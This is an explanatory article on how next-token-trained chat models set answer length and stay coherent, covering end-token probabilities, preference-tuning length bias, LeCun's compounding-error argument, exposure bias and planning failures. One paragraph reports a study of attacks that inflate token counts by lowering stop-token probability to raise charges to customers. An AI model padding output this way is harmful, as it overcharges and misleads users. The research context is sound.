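# Length and focus in chat models trained by next-token prediction

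## How a chat model writes an answer and decides when to stop

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network that uses many adjustable numbers (its parameters) to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it. In post-training, they tune it on example answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better and, increasingly, on tasks whose results a program can check.

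Researchers disagree about how this procedure affects the length and focus of replies. Some argue that a system that picks one piece of text at a time must drift, because every small mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. Others see nothing in the method that rules out long, orderly writing. Researchers also disagree about padding. Tuned models often say more than a question needs, and it is unclear how much of this comes from the tuning and how much reflects what readers actually like. Both disputes depend on the mechanics of how these models produce text and stop.

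### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols. The usual method for choosing tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string "abcababc", in which the most common pair is "ab". Replacing "ab" with "d" gives "dcddc", and replacing "dc" with "e" gives "ede", which shortens the string from eight symbols to three. On real English text, this method produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and a few paragraphs contain several hundred.

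The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Good" a probability of 0.01 as an opening, "morning" 0.4 after "Good", and the end of the text 0.1 after "Good morning". The complete text "Good morning" then has probability 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.0004. Any distribution over texts can be broken into next-token probabilities this way, including the distribution of carefully planned essays. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) therefore point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that some next-token predictor exists for every distribution, though training may not find it.

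Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the log loss small. For one text the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and developers average it over the training set. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, pushing this number down is the same as making the complete training texts as probable as possible, an equivalence on which Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, build their analysis. "Next-token" describes how the sum breaks up. The quantity that training improves belongs to the whole sequence.

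Baptista and colleagues derive the same loss from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two agree. The divergence between the true distribution of texts and the model's distribution equals a sum over positions. Each term compares the true next-token probabilities with the model's, averaged over openings from real text. If the network is flexible enough to match the true probabilities everywhere, the loss is lowest exactly when it does. This result depends on the network being flexible enough and on the openings coming from real text, and much of the disagreement about long outputs is about what happens when one of these conditions fails.

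### Human prefixes in training, the model's own in use

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland." Given the text up to "is", the network produces probabilities for the next token. If it favours "Sydney", the loss goes up and the parameters shift a little, but at the next position the network still receives the human author's "Canberra" instead of its own guess. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

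In use, the program has to choose each token itself, because no author supplies the right word. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one by some rule (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. If the program picks "Sydney", every later token depends on a text that contains "Sydney", and "which lies inland" becomes an unlikely continuation.

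Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that people often conflate these two procedures because both are called next-token prediction. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a feedback loop that the training objective seems to ignore, in which the tokens a model generates depend on earlier tokens from the same, possibly imperfect, model. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias, and the best-known argument against long outputs starts from it. How much it matters should depend on the number of tokens in the output, which theorists call the horizon and write as H.

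How much a bad token matters also depends on what the user wants from the output. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model writes out intermediate steps and then a final answer. Training compares every token with a reference text, while the test has the model continue from its own tokens and checks only the last one. A clumsy or even wrong intermediate token does no harm if the model still reaches the right answer. An essay has no such final token, and a mistake halfway through remains part of what the user reads.

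### The end token

This loop doesn't set the answer's length in advance. Generation stops when the model chooses the end token, a vocabulary entry that means "the text is over". At every step, the model chooses between this token and all the other entries. In a chat product, software first formats the conversation using a chat template, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The template adds special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there.

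*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) calls the chance that the model picks the end token at a given step the stop-token probability. In the simplest case, this probability has the same value p at every step. The chance that the response ends at exactly step n is then (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, and the mean length is 1/p tokens, counting the end token. A constant 1% chance of stopping gives a mean of 100 tokens, and a constant 0.5% chance gives 200.

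| Chance of stopping at each step | Mean length (tokens) | Median length (tokens) | Responses longer than 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 35 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 139 | 22% |
| 0.25% | 400 | 277 | 47% |

So lowering the end token's probability from 1% to 0.5%, a change to one probability among tens of thousands, doubles the length of the average answer. The network gives each token a raw score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The end token's score has to fall by only about 0.7 relative to the others for this to happen. A further fall of the same size doubles the length again.

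In practice, the probability of stopping varies widely within an answer. The end token has almost no chance in the middle of a sentence but may be very likely after a complete answer. A slightly more realistic assumption than a constant probability is that an answer can end only at a paragraph break. If each paragraph is 80 tokens long and the answer has a 50% chance of ending at each break, the mean length is two paragraphs, or 160 tokens. If the chance is 25%, the mean is four paragraphs, or 320 tokens. The length then depends on a few choices between finishing and adding another paragraph, which is roughly where a reader notices padding.

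*The More It Says, the More You Pay* studies the inflation of token counts by companies that sell access to models and charge by the token. The attacks it examines show how strongly response length is linked to the probability of the stop token. Introducing an attack sharply lowered the average stop-token probability, although stronger versions did not cause another drop of similar size. The average is limited evidence, because it has to be low whenever responses are long. When a program samples tokens from the model's own probabilities and lets each response end by itself, the stop probabilities along a response sum to 1 on average, so a longer response spreads that sum over more tokens. The measurement confirms that answers grew because the stop token became less likely, but it does not show why that happened.

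A response can also end because it hits a limit. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) distinguishes this from the model finishing on its own. If a model would have finished after T tokens and the service allows at most C, the recorded length is the smaller of T and C, and a response cut off by the limit may contain no final answer. Averaging these recorded lengths underestimates how long the responses would have been without the limit. An average over completed responses alone is also biased, because it leaves out the longest ones.

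Although no setting fixes the length of an answer, the network can still carry information about it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a simple predictor can estimate the number of remaining tokens from the internal activations of mid-sized chat models. Whether the model picks the end token at a particular step may depend on something that was present in the network much earlier.

### Learning to stop from examples

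A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, is bad at ending an answer. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly adds "George W. Bush", but then goes on to the governor of Florida, a convention on new varieties of plants and the calendar for 2009. This is consistent with its pretraining, because the model continues the text as it would a web page, and web pages seldom stop after three more words.

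Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the texts. Developers collect prompts with good answers, put them into the chat template, and train on them with the same log loss as before. The one difference in the formula is that the sum runs only over the tokens of the answer y, while the prompt x serves as context:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

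Each example answer ends with the end token, so the model learns when to stop the same way it learns to predict any other token. Training lowers the end token's probability wherever the writer carried on and raises it where the writer finished. Lambert describes a small run that shows this effect, in which a base model with about a billion parameters is trained on No Robots, a set of human-written examples. Before this training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers cleanly.

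An SFT model therefore learns how long its answers should be from its training examples. If the writers of those examples explained things at length, the model will too, even if no one intended it.

### Learning from preferences

Example answers show a model what to imitate, but they do not tell it which of two acceptable answers is better. For that, developers collect comparisons. A person (or another model) sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

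$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model usually gives the complete answer a single score, so length can influence that score like any other property of the text. A preference for length that quality does not explain is called length bias.

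Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then tunes the chat model to earn high scores. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the model from which it started, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers that the model itself generates. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the starting model, and a larger β makes it stronger. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training to maximise the reward alone will lead to answers that score well but read badly.

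The expectation in that formula is taken over the model's own answers. Baptista and colleagues note that, unlike pretraining and fine-tuning, this objective requires the model to generate text. RLHF therefore trains a model on prefixes it generated itself, which makes the gap between training and use left by teacher forcing much smaller at this stage.

The KL penalty discourages strange text much more strongly than it discourages extra text of the ordinary kind. In the stopping example, suppose tuning halves a constant stop probability from 1% to 0.5% and changes nothing else. Each step then adds about 0.0015 to the divergence, for a total of about 0.31 over an average of 200 steps. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a penalty weight of 0.04 in its standard runs. With that weight, the penalty for doubling the length is 0.012 points of reward, and a lead of 0.012 on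 the Bradley–Terry scale is a preference of 50.3% to 49.7%. A reward model that favoured longer answers by more than this would make the change worthwhile. The penalty is larger where the starting model gave stopping a high probability. Cutting a 90% chance of stopping to 45% at a single step adds about 0.63 to the divergence, but that is still only 0.025 points of reward.

### Objective, generation and data

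The training objective, the procedure that generates text, and the texts and judgements used in training can each change while the others stay the same. People arguing about "next-token prediction" tend to conflate them.

SFT changes the training data but keeps the pretraining loss and token-by-token generation. After SFT, a model that had wandered from George W. Bush to plant varieties answers and stops, so neither the loss nor left-to-right generation can have been enough on its own to cause the wandering. RLHF changes the objective and also leaves generation as it was. Generation can also be changed without retraining. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention wrapping a trained model in a program that checks for errors and backtracks.

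Some models don't write from left to right. DiffusionGemma works on all the positions of a reply at once and refines them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes how it answered a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. The model estimated the length before it had settled on the wording. After the first pass, it predicted with near certainty that every position beyond the 55th would be empty, and the final reply was 50 tokens long. This example doesn't isolate the effect of left-to-right generation, because diffusion models also train on a different objective, but it shows that an ordinary chat model's way of ending an answer is one design among several.

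Today's models combine all of this. Lambert treats the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the classic one. It had three steps: SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model, and RLHF. In 2024, Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, and added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, that kind of reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, and Lambert reports that its share has been growing since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. It also says OpenAI trained the model to include only the context that matters in its outputs. OpenAI describes alignment improvements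 in a safety overview of the same model, ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning.

A current chat model is therefore poor evidence about training by next-token prediction alone. If such a model writes ten coherent pages, that counts against the claim that token-by-token generation must become incoherent, because the model generates text this way however it was trained. It does not show that the log loss would have been sufficient without the later training stages. Base models and models with only SFT are a better test of that. For verbosity, the informative comparison is between the same model before and after preference tuning.

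### Coherence, focus and length

A text is coherent if its parts fit together: later statements do not contradict earlier ones, names and pronouns keep their referents, and each step of an argument follows from something already there. It is on topic if its parts serve the request. The continuation from Llama's base model fails mainly by being off topic. Most of its sentences are readable, but almost none has anything to do with who was president. A story that changes its heroine's age halfway through may be on topic, but it is incoherent.

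Appropriate length is harder to define because it depends on the reader. A workable definition is the length at which an answer contains what the request needs and little else, and verbosity is any text beyond that. An expert and a beginner who ask the same question may need answers of quite different lengths, so a token count alone cannot show that an answer is verbose. Some tests still try to correct for length. For example, OpenAI's launch post gives a length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark.

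Many current models also write reasoning before they answer, and the product may hide that text or show only a summary. The model generates the reasoning in the same loop, and the visible answer depends on it, but the two should be measured separately. OpenAI evaluates GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning apart from its replies, testing how easily a monitor can follow it. If a model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then two sentences for the user, someone studying verbosity would measure only the two sentences, while someone studying how errors build up would include all the reasoning in the horizon, since a mistake in any token can affect what follows.

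## The case that small errors must ruin long outputs

The best-known argument against long outputs comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He argues that a program that generates text by committing to one token after another will eventually commit to a wrong one. Research on imitation learning adds a reason to expect that one mistake will lead to more. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue separately that training on human prefixes can keep a model from learning to plan at all.

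### LeCun's formula

Picture all possible token sequences as a tree that starts at the prompt and branches at every step, with one branch for each token in the vocabulary. Inside it is a smaller tree of correct answers. In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the model out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if the model stays inside n times in a row:

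$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. The formula allows for many correct answers to the same question, so writing "large" where a human wrote "big" does not count as an error.

| Chance of error per token (e) | Length at which success halves | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens |
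|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,314 tokens | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each token fails on most answers of 1,000 tokens. To make answers ten times as long without losing reliability, developers have to make errors ten times rarer. In 2023, LeCun accepted that training can shrink e, the chance of an error at each token, but claimed that it cannot remove the problem. If e stays at any fixed value above zero, the chance of a correct answer goes to zero as answers get longer. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces his posts.

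LeCun showed the same slide unchanged at Harvard the following March, in his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). He used it again at New York University on 10 September 2025, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The formula is missing from the text of his slides for *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026). There he writes that generative prediction "works great for text" but fails on video, sensor readings and other continuous data. The Decoder reported that he made the same distinction in a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown. He still advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, but no longer mainly because errors pile up in text.

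### Constant, independent and unrecoverable errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

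How much these assumptions matter depends on what counts as leaving the tree. On a strict reading, a token leaves it only if no continuation could make the answer correct. Recovery is then impossible by definition, and independence isn't needed either. Let e_t be the chance of leaving at step t for answers that are still correct at that point. The chain rule gives, exactly,

$$P(\text{correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

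On this reading, the argument depends only on how e_t changes with length. If e_t never falls below some fixed positive value, LeCun's conclusion follows. If it falls quickly enough, the conclusion fails. For example, if e_t = 0.01/t², the first token carries a 1% risk, but the chance of success stays above 98% at any length. The risk could also be concentrated in a few places. If a 10,000-token answer contains 20 hard decisions, each with a 1% risk, and no risk elsewhere, it will be correct 82% of the time. A defender of LeCun can reply that longer proofs and reports usually contain more hard decisions, so the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of those decisions.

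The strict reading also makes e hard to measure. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and corrects itself in the next sentence. If the reader accepts a corrected answer, "Sydney" never took the model out of the tree, so counting wrong tokens does not measure e.

On a looser reading, any wrong token counts as an error, and a model can get back on track after one. Miranda suggests describing this with two states, on track and off track, and a probability r of returning at each step. If e is 1% and r is 10%, the chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r), or 91%, however long the output becomes. LeCun's formula gives 0.004% at 1,000 tokens for the same e. The 91% is the relevant figure for a calculation in which only the last line matters. It is much less reassuring for a contract, because every clause has to be right and the model would still go off track about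 nine times in 1,000 tokens. Miranda leaves open which description fits real systems, especially those that use a program to check the output, and proposes testing this.

### The argument from imitation learning

LeCun's formula doesn't depend on how developers trained the model. In training, the model predicts the next token of text written by people, but in use it continues its own output. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is a reason to think that errors might not be independent and that one error might make later ones more likely.

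In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. A program that learns to drive from a driver who always stays in the lane never sees anyone steer back from the verge. If a small mistake takes it there, the situation is unfamiliar and it is more likely to make another mistake. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived an upper limit on the total damage. Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert would encounter, and loses one point for each bad step. In the worst case, the first mistake spoils every later step. If H is the total number of steps, a first mistake at step t has a probability of at most ε and loses at most H − t + 1 points. Summing over all steps gives εH(H + 1)/2, which is no more than εH².

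Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, apply this result to language. Teacher forcing, they point out, is the same procedure as behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, with tokens as the actions and prefixes as the situations. They measure regret, which is the extra loss a model suffers on its own prefixes compared with a perfect model, and place it between two limits:

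$$H\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{regret}\;\le\;H^2\varepsilon$$

The lower limit applies if one error does not make others more likely. With ε at 0.001 and 100 tokens, the limits are 0.1 and 10. Doubling the length doubles the lower limit and quadruples the upper one. LeCun's unrecoverable errors come close to the worst case, because a model that goes off track with probability 0.1% per token and never returns is off track for about 5 of its first 100 tokens on average. But actual error can be below the upper limit, and theorists have since proved bounds that, under some conditions, do not grow with length.

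To see where a real model falls, Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia articles and let it continue each one to a maximum of 512 tokens. The true distribution of English is unknown, so they used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia articles in place of a perfect model. Accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

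The effect is smaller than the shape of the curve might suggest. When the program always picked the most probable token, the total was 61% above the lower limit, or about 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation. In the worst case, it would be 500 times as large at 500 tokens. The stand-in is also a weakness, because the experiment measures how far one GPT-2's output differs from what another would write.

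Arora and colleagues also found that the usual measure of a language model, its average log loss on unseen human text, does not capture the accumulation of errors. This loss had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per step on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own prefixes. However, they also cite Tianxing He and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that language models can recover from bad prefixes on their own. A commenter in the forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that text unlike the training data need not be false or incoherent. A model has to be able to continue prefixes it has never seen anyway, because almost every new conversation contains some.

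### Repetition loops and empty translations

These arguments were persuasive partly because the models of the time failed visibly. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues described "neural text degeneration", in which models that could assign sensible probabilities to human text produced dull, repetitive text when a program searched for the most probable continuation. Arora and colleagues give an example that begins with a ship trapped by a blockade during the American Civil War. GPT-2, picking the most probable token each time, wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" and then repeated the sentence until it reached the length limit.

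The comparison covered several ways of choosing tokens from the same model. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial texts at each step. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's probabilities, and top-p sampling leaves out the least likely tokens.

| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error from accumulation | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, five texts | 70% | 0.81 |
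| Most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 0.22 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

Because the model and its error per step were the same throughout, Arora and colleagues attribute the differences in quality largely to accumulated errors. Some of the differences have a simpler explanation. If a model gives a repeated phrase a 40% chance and divides the other 60% among hundreds of alternatives, a program that always takes the most probable option repeats the phrase every time, while sampling repeats it 40% of the time. Less repetition did not make the text true, either. At temperature 1.2, GPT-2 continued the blockade story with an invented arrest of General Grant at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

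Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found a stranger failure in machine translation, also in 2019. Translation programs normally examine only a few promising candidates. Stahlberg and Byrne instead searched exhaustively for the most probable output under their model. For more than half of the test sentences, that output was the empty translation, an end token with nothing before it.

A small error can make a blank translation more probable than a good one. Human translators almost never leave a sentence blank, so a model that gives the end token a 0.1% chance at the first step is only slightly wrong. But if a good translation has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7³⁰, or about 0.002%, which makes the blank more than 40 times as probable. Good translations can still be far more likely as a group because there are many of them, so the blank is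 favored only when a program looks for the single most probable output.

Chat services usually sample, which avoids much of this trouble. Their models are also far larger than the GPT-2 in these experiments, and RLHF trains them on text they generated themselves. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suggests that the leading companies have used scale, better data and post-training to lower the error rate until models can handle the lengths people need. The evidence, which Miranda calls circumstantial, is that in 2022 a person had to watch nearly every step a model took, while by 2026 models routinely took many steps in a row unsupervised.

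In slides from March 2024, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good at. In slides from April 2026, he asked why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. Long proofs are a hard case for his formula because a single false step can ruin a proof. These successes don't contradict the formula, which allows a high chance of success at any finite length if e is small enough. But they do mean that "doomed" was a poor description of models at the lengths people use.

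### A planning task that training fails to teach

Both LeCun's argument and the imitation bound assume a model that is nearly right at each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small task on which training does not produce such a model.

The task uses a graph in which several arms lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of links, a start (the central node) and a goal (the end of one arm), and has to write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the links are 4→88, 15→60, 7→31, 23→9, 88→52, 7→15, 31→4 and 60→23, the start is 7 and the goal is 9. The answer is 7, 15, 60, 23, 9. A person would probably work backwards from the goal and then reverse the list, because only 23 leads to 9, only 60 leads to 23, only 15 leads to 60, and only 7 leads to 15.

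In training, the model sees the correct prefix before each prediction:

1. To predict 60, it has "7, 15" in front of it. Only one link starts at 15, so it can look up that link and copy the other end.
2. The same lookup gives 23 and then 9. None of these predictions requires knowing the goal.
3. Only the choice between 15 and 31, right after the start, requires looking ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. Once a model has learned the lookup, it can learn more about planning only from the first choice, not from the later nodes. The first choice is very hard to learn alone, because the model has to chain several backward lookups and gets no credit for a partly correct chain. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find one combination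 out of 100,000.

In their tests, the models reached almost perfect accuracy on most of the training graphs but guessed on new graphs of the same shape. Two of the changes they tried help to locate the fault. One was to have the model write the path backwards from the goal. The other, teacherless training, replaces the correct prefix with meaningless dummy tokens, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. The results for GPT-2 Large were:

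| Arms | Path length (nodes) | Guessing | Standard training | Path reversed | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Mamba, a network with a different internal design, also guessed after standard training, so the fault isn't specific to the transformer, the design behind GPT-2. The errors did not accumulate, either. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, a small transformer completed even 40-node paths with high accuracy. When they supplied a wrong one, models usually followed the wrong arm to its end without further errors. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two kinds of failure by arguing that a model that has never learned a crucial early token will probably get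 it wrong in use, and that a cascade of further errors can follow, though in the graph task the first choice is the only mistake.

If a program could reject wrong guesses, a model that guesses between two paths would need only two attempts on average. But a task with ten independent choices of this kind would take about 1,000 attempts if the program could check only the finished answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan think stories might suffer in the same way. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex, and the reader later learns that Bob was a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's author must have planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. In training, a model predicts the explanation with the betrayal already in its context, so it can learn to write an explanation that fits without learning to plan a betrayal that has a good one. They expect such a model to write arbitrary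 twists with contrived resolutions.

That is a conjecture. They did not test it on stories or try very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They also acknowledge that giving the model examples that spell out the intermediate steps before the answer can avoid the failure. A chat model that listed the path backwards in its reasoning before answering would be doing the easy version of the task.

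### Proposed remedies

Teacherless training is an extreme form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several future tokens at once. Where it worked on the graphs, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, so it appears to have found the backward solution by itself, as intended. But the method failed completely on the longest paths and on the graphs with the most arms. Of the two models that started without pretraining, only one learned anything, and only on the simplest graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, also notes that the method did not work consistently, but accepts its successes as evidence against teacher forcing.

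A further difficulty with ordinary writing is that a request usually has many good answers. If "Good morning" and "Hello there" are equally likely replies, a model that chooses each position separately will write "Good there" a quarter of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested the method on three-digit addition, where models trained with it learned faster than those trained the standard way, but a little slower than those that wrote the digits in reverse. The graph problems and sums each have one right answer, so these results are weak evidence about essays.

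Unlike next-token models, diffusion language models can still change a word near the beginning after the end has taken shape. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that developers add noise to an example and train the network to move it a little closer to the original. The model therefore practises on flawed inputs, which teacher forcing doesn't provide, but these flaws are artificial and may not resemble the model's own mistakes. DiffusionGemma shows that the approach can produce a chat model, but its 50-token explanation of photosynthesis is too short to test whether revision keeps a long answer coherent.

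LeCun's preferred alternative is the energy-based model, which gives a whole output a single score, low if its parts fit together and high if they don't. It doesn't have to commit to one token at a time, so errors don't compound from token to token. Miranda explains that turning these scores into probabilities takes far more computation than in an ordinary model. An ordinary model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens adds up 50,000 terms at each step, or 5 million for a 100-token text. An energy-based model would have to add up a term for every possible text of that length, and the number of such texts has 470 digits. There are ways to train without that sum, but producing an output still requires finding a good text among all the candidates. Miranda proposes converting existing language models into energy-based ones, but gives no measurements on long outputs.

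A simpler compromise is to let an ordinary model write several candidates and have a second network choose among them. LeCun counts this as search and says that such systems are no longer pure language models. On his own formula, the gain can be very large if the checking happens along the way. With an e of 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens and a perfect checker that sees only complete answers, the model would need about 22,000 attempts on average, or 220 million tokens. If the checker can approve each 1,000-token part before the model goes on, each part takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole answer takes about 27,000 tokens. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, is close to such a checker. Nothing similar exists for judging whether an essay stays focused, and a checker that missed some mistakes would bring back part of the exponential decline.

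LeCun's larger redesign, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details. The results he presented in April 2026 were for images, video and robot planning, where he thinks token prediction fails, and not for long text.

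## The case that the objective is sufficient

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, minimising the ordinary log loss produces a model whose complete outputs are close to real text, however long they are. They dispute the assumption behind most proposed replacements for next-token prediction, that training on one token at a time leaves a fixed error rate, which generation then compounds. Their methods come from imitation learning, as does the worst case in which errors grow with the square of the length.

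### From token losses to whole texts

Minimising the summed log loss selects the model that makes the complete training texts most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and Foster and colleagues could apply standard results about it. Suppose the network can become any of |Π| different models, and one of them is the true distribution P*. After training on n independent texts, the selected model P̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

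$$D_H^2(\hat P,P^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions. To compute it, take the square roots of the two probabilities of each possible text, square the difference between them, and add up the results for all texts:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

The result is 0 if the distributions agree and 2 if they have no text in common. For a single toss, a fair coin is 0.01 away from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and 0.59 away from one that always lands heads. If the model gives a real text zero probability, that text adds only its true probability to this sum, but it makes the KL divergence infinite.

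The limit on distance also limits the loss in quality. If a reader scores every text from 0 to 1 by any standard, such as coherence or the correctness of a proof, the model's average score is at most D_H (the square root of the quantity above) below the average for texts from the true distribution, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training texts and δ at 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037 and the distance at most 0.061, so the model loses at most 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. With a million training texts, it loses at most 0.6. These limits do not depend on the length of the texts. If every prompt has exactly one right reply, Foster and colleagues give a tighter limit of four times the squared distance, or 1.5 points in the first case.

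A model with a single parameter shows why the total error doesn't depend on text length. Suppose each text is a series of H tosses of a coin, and the model has to learn the coin's bias. The n training texts contain nH tosses, so longer texts also give a better estimate. Each toss adds about 1/(4nH) to the squared distance on average, so all H tosses together add about 1/(4n). Making the texts ten times as long gives ten times as many tosses, each adding a tenth as much error. LeCun's formula for an answer of H tokens, (1 − e)ᴴ, goes to zero as H grows because e stays fixed. If e is instead 0.1/H, the chance of success stays near 90% at any length.

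This argument seems to leave out exposure bias, and the case with one right reply shows why it can. Up to the first token where the model's reply differs from the correct one, the model's prefix is identical to the human prefix, so the model is continuing the kind of text it was trained on. After that token, the reply has already failed, and further mistakes cannot lower a pass-or-fail score again. The chance that a difference occurs somewhere is therefore the same whether the human or the model supplies the prefixes. Foster and colleagues consider this symmetry perhaps the most critical step of their proof. A score that awards a point for every good token can still drop more on longer texts, because there are more points to lose.

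The theorem assumes that the model trains on complete texts of the length it will later write, so it does not cover a model trained on single pages that has to produce fifty. It also requires a class of models that does not grow with text length. Transformers meet this condition more easily than a network with separate parameters for each position would, because they use the same parameters at every position.

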